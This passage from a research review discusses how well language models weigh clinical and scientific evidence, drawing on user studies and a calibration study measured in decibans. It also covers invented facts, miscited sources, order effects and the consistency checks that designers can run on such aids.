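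Compared with search, the model put the correct diagnosis on seven more lists in a hundred, but at the top of only one more. It helped internists think of diseases but did not clearly help them choose between them, which is the step that evidence for and against is meant to improve. One participant said that in complex cases the model tended to draw conclusions from isolated symptoms. Internists with the model also did worse than the model alone, so they must sometimes have left out a correct diagnosis that it could have given them. The journal had picked the cases as puzzles and the descriptions included all the relevant clues, and McDuff and colleagues caution against applying the results to ordinary patients.

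### How well models weigh evidence

The language models in these user studies were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Google model from 2023. Newer models write better, but they may not judge the strength of evidence better. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using Turing's decibans to measure how much a piece of evidence changes a model's belief.

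Each test item states a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one cancer cell line. The model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. It then receives the results of up to 16 related experiments and revises the probability as they accumulate. If one result moves the probability from 20% to 50%, the model has given that result a weight of 6 decibans. The researchers knew from published data whether each hypothesis was true, so they could check whether a 6-deciban shift in the model's answer corresponded to a 6-deciban change in the real odds.

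For every model, the real odds changed by less than the model's answers did. The largest overreaction came from Qwen3, an open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Each deciban of change in its answers matched a change of only 0.13 decibans in the real odds, so its shifts were about eight times too large. For a patient with odds of 1 to 9 on an embolism, a finding worth 1.3 decibans should raise the probability to 13%. An error of that size would count the finding as 10 decibans and raise the probability to 53%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading commercial models, overreacted less than Qwen3 did.

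Given one true and one false hypothesis, these two models gave the true one the higher probability about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%, because the probabilities they stated were generally too low. This may be partly because exactly half the hypotheses in the test were true. In practice, most guesses about a drug and a gene are probably false, so a low starting probability is sensible. The share of true hypotheses in the test can't explain the overreaction, because Igoe and colleagues measured it in a way that does not depend on the starting probability.

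On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. This suggests that a language model can sort findings into evidence for and against a hypothesis more reliably than it can state their strength. If so, a designer could use the model for sorting and take the strengths from published counts where they exist. The researchers supplied short, structured laboratory results, so the test is only indirect evidence about the paragraphs a model writes about a patient.

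Igoe and colleagues then retrained Qwen3 by rewarding it for good Brier scores, which brought one version close to correct weights, with each deciban it added worth 0.89 of a deciban. Another version, trained with a different objective, made the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.177, but each deciban it added was worth only 0.41 of a deciban. A model can therefore forecast well overall without weighing single findings correctly. An aid that shows the findings but hides the forecast needs correct weights more than it needs good forecasts.

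### Invented facts and false citations

One claim in Si and colleagues' study was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he actually ranked fifth. Working from the same Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-3.5 gave the correct rank when asked to refute the claim and the false one when asked to support it. Both answers cited Wikipedia, and the false answer misled some readers.

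In a pilot for the study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians asked the model about laboratory values and scans that the case did not mention, and it made up answers. The researchers then warned participants to ask only about information in the case. That warning would be hard to follow in practice, because a doctor who suspects an embolism wants to ask about the finding that would confirm it or rule it out, and that finding may not have been recorded.

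A simple program can catch some of these errors by searching the source for each quotation and the patient's record for each finding, and displaying only those it can match. It would not catch an accurate quotation that is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Adding citations isn't enough either. Si and colleagues linked the model's explanation to the paragraphs in their combined display, and when the model was wrong, readers were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had only the paragraphs. Warren and colleagues told participants to assume that the evidence documents were reasonably reliable, but that assumption isn't safe for a passage that a model has paraphrased. Yin and colleagues hope that users will contest invented evidence, but users can do so only if they notice it.

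### Equal space for unequal cases

A model told to argue against a true claim will usually find something to write. Si and colleagues also used the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. In its refutation, the model mentioned proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had been there. It also wrote that Neptune had 14 moons and that this contradicted the claim. The refutation had as much space on the screen as the correct paragraph beside it.

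Readers coped partly because they could see that some arguments were weak. In 42% of the reasons they gave, they had compared the two sides and chosen the more convincing one. In another 27%, both paragraphs supported the same answer because the model had failed to argue for the wrong one. A more capable model might remove both clues by writing a fluent case for any answer.

Freedman and colleagues' "N/A" option partly solves this problem by letting one side stay empty. But it depends on the model recognising that it has no good argument, and the Neptune paragraph suggests that GPT-3.5 might not have recognised this. If the display also printed likelihood ratios where they exist, as a forensic report does, the doctor would see that one column held a single finding worth 12 decibans and the other held five sentences with no likelihood ratio to support them.

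### The order of the findings

The order of evidence affects models as well as readers. Igoe and colleagues presented the same results in different orders and found that some models gave extra weight to those that came first. In the version of Qwen3 that made the best forecasts, the effect was about one deciban, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change a person could perceive. Having a model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect by about half a deciban.

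They found a larger error when they paired a supporting result with a matching contrary one. The weight of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate weights. When the original Qwen3 answered without reasoning, the pair's weight differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans, nearly a factor of six in the odds. Retraining on Brier scores cut the difference to less than one deciban. In an aid with two columns, a model's ratings of single findings may therefore not add up to its rating of the whole case.

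A designer can check for both errors by running the same findings through the model several times in different orders and combinations. If the ratings change, the screen can show the range. Varying which column appears first would also spread any effect of column order across readers, though it would not remove that effect for an individual doctor.

### Evidence that changes with the hypothesis

Joe Torre's ranking changed because the researchers changed the question. In hypothesis-driven support, the user always chooses the question, so if one doctor names embolism and another names heart failure, each may read that the man's fast pulse supports their own diagnosis.

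Comparing two named hypotheses exposes the problem. If the model rates the recent operation as 4 times more probable with an embolism than with heart failure, it should rate it as a quarter as probable when the doctor reverses the question. An answer of one-half would show that at least one of the ratings is wrong, even if nobody knows the true figure. A designer can also have the program list the findings in the record before anyone names a hypothesis, much as the forensic scientist wrote down her expectations before examining the coat. The model must then comment on every listed finding for every hypothesis, so it cannot leave out those that don't fit.

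Freedman and colleagues suggest taking several answers from one model or combining several models, and *MArgE* (2025) merges arguments from more than one model. This should help with random errors, but it would help less with mistakes the models share, which are likely when they have learned from much of the same text.

A hospital could run all these consistency checks on its own records without knowing any final diagnoses. But a consistent model can still rate every finding at twice its true weight. Detecting this error requires cases with known outcomes, and a correction that works in one field may not work in another. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance, depending on which area was left out.
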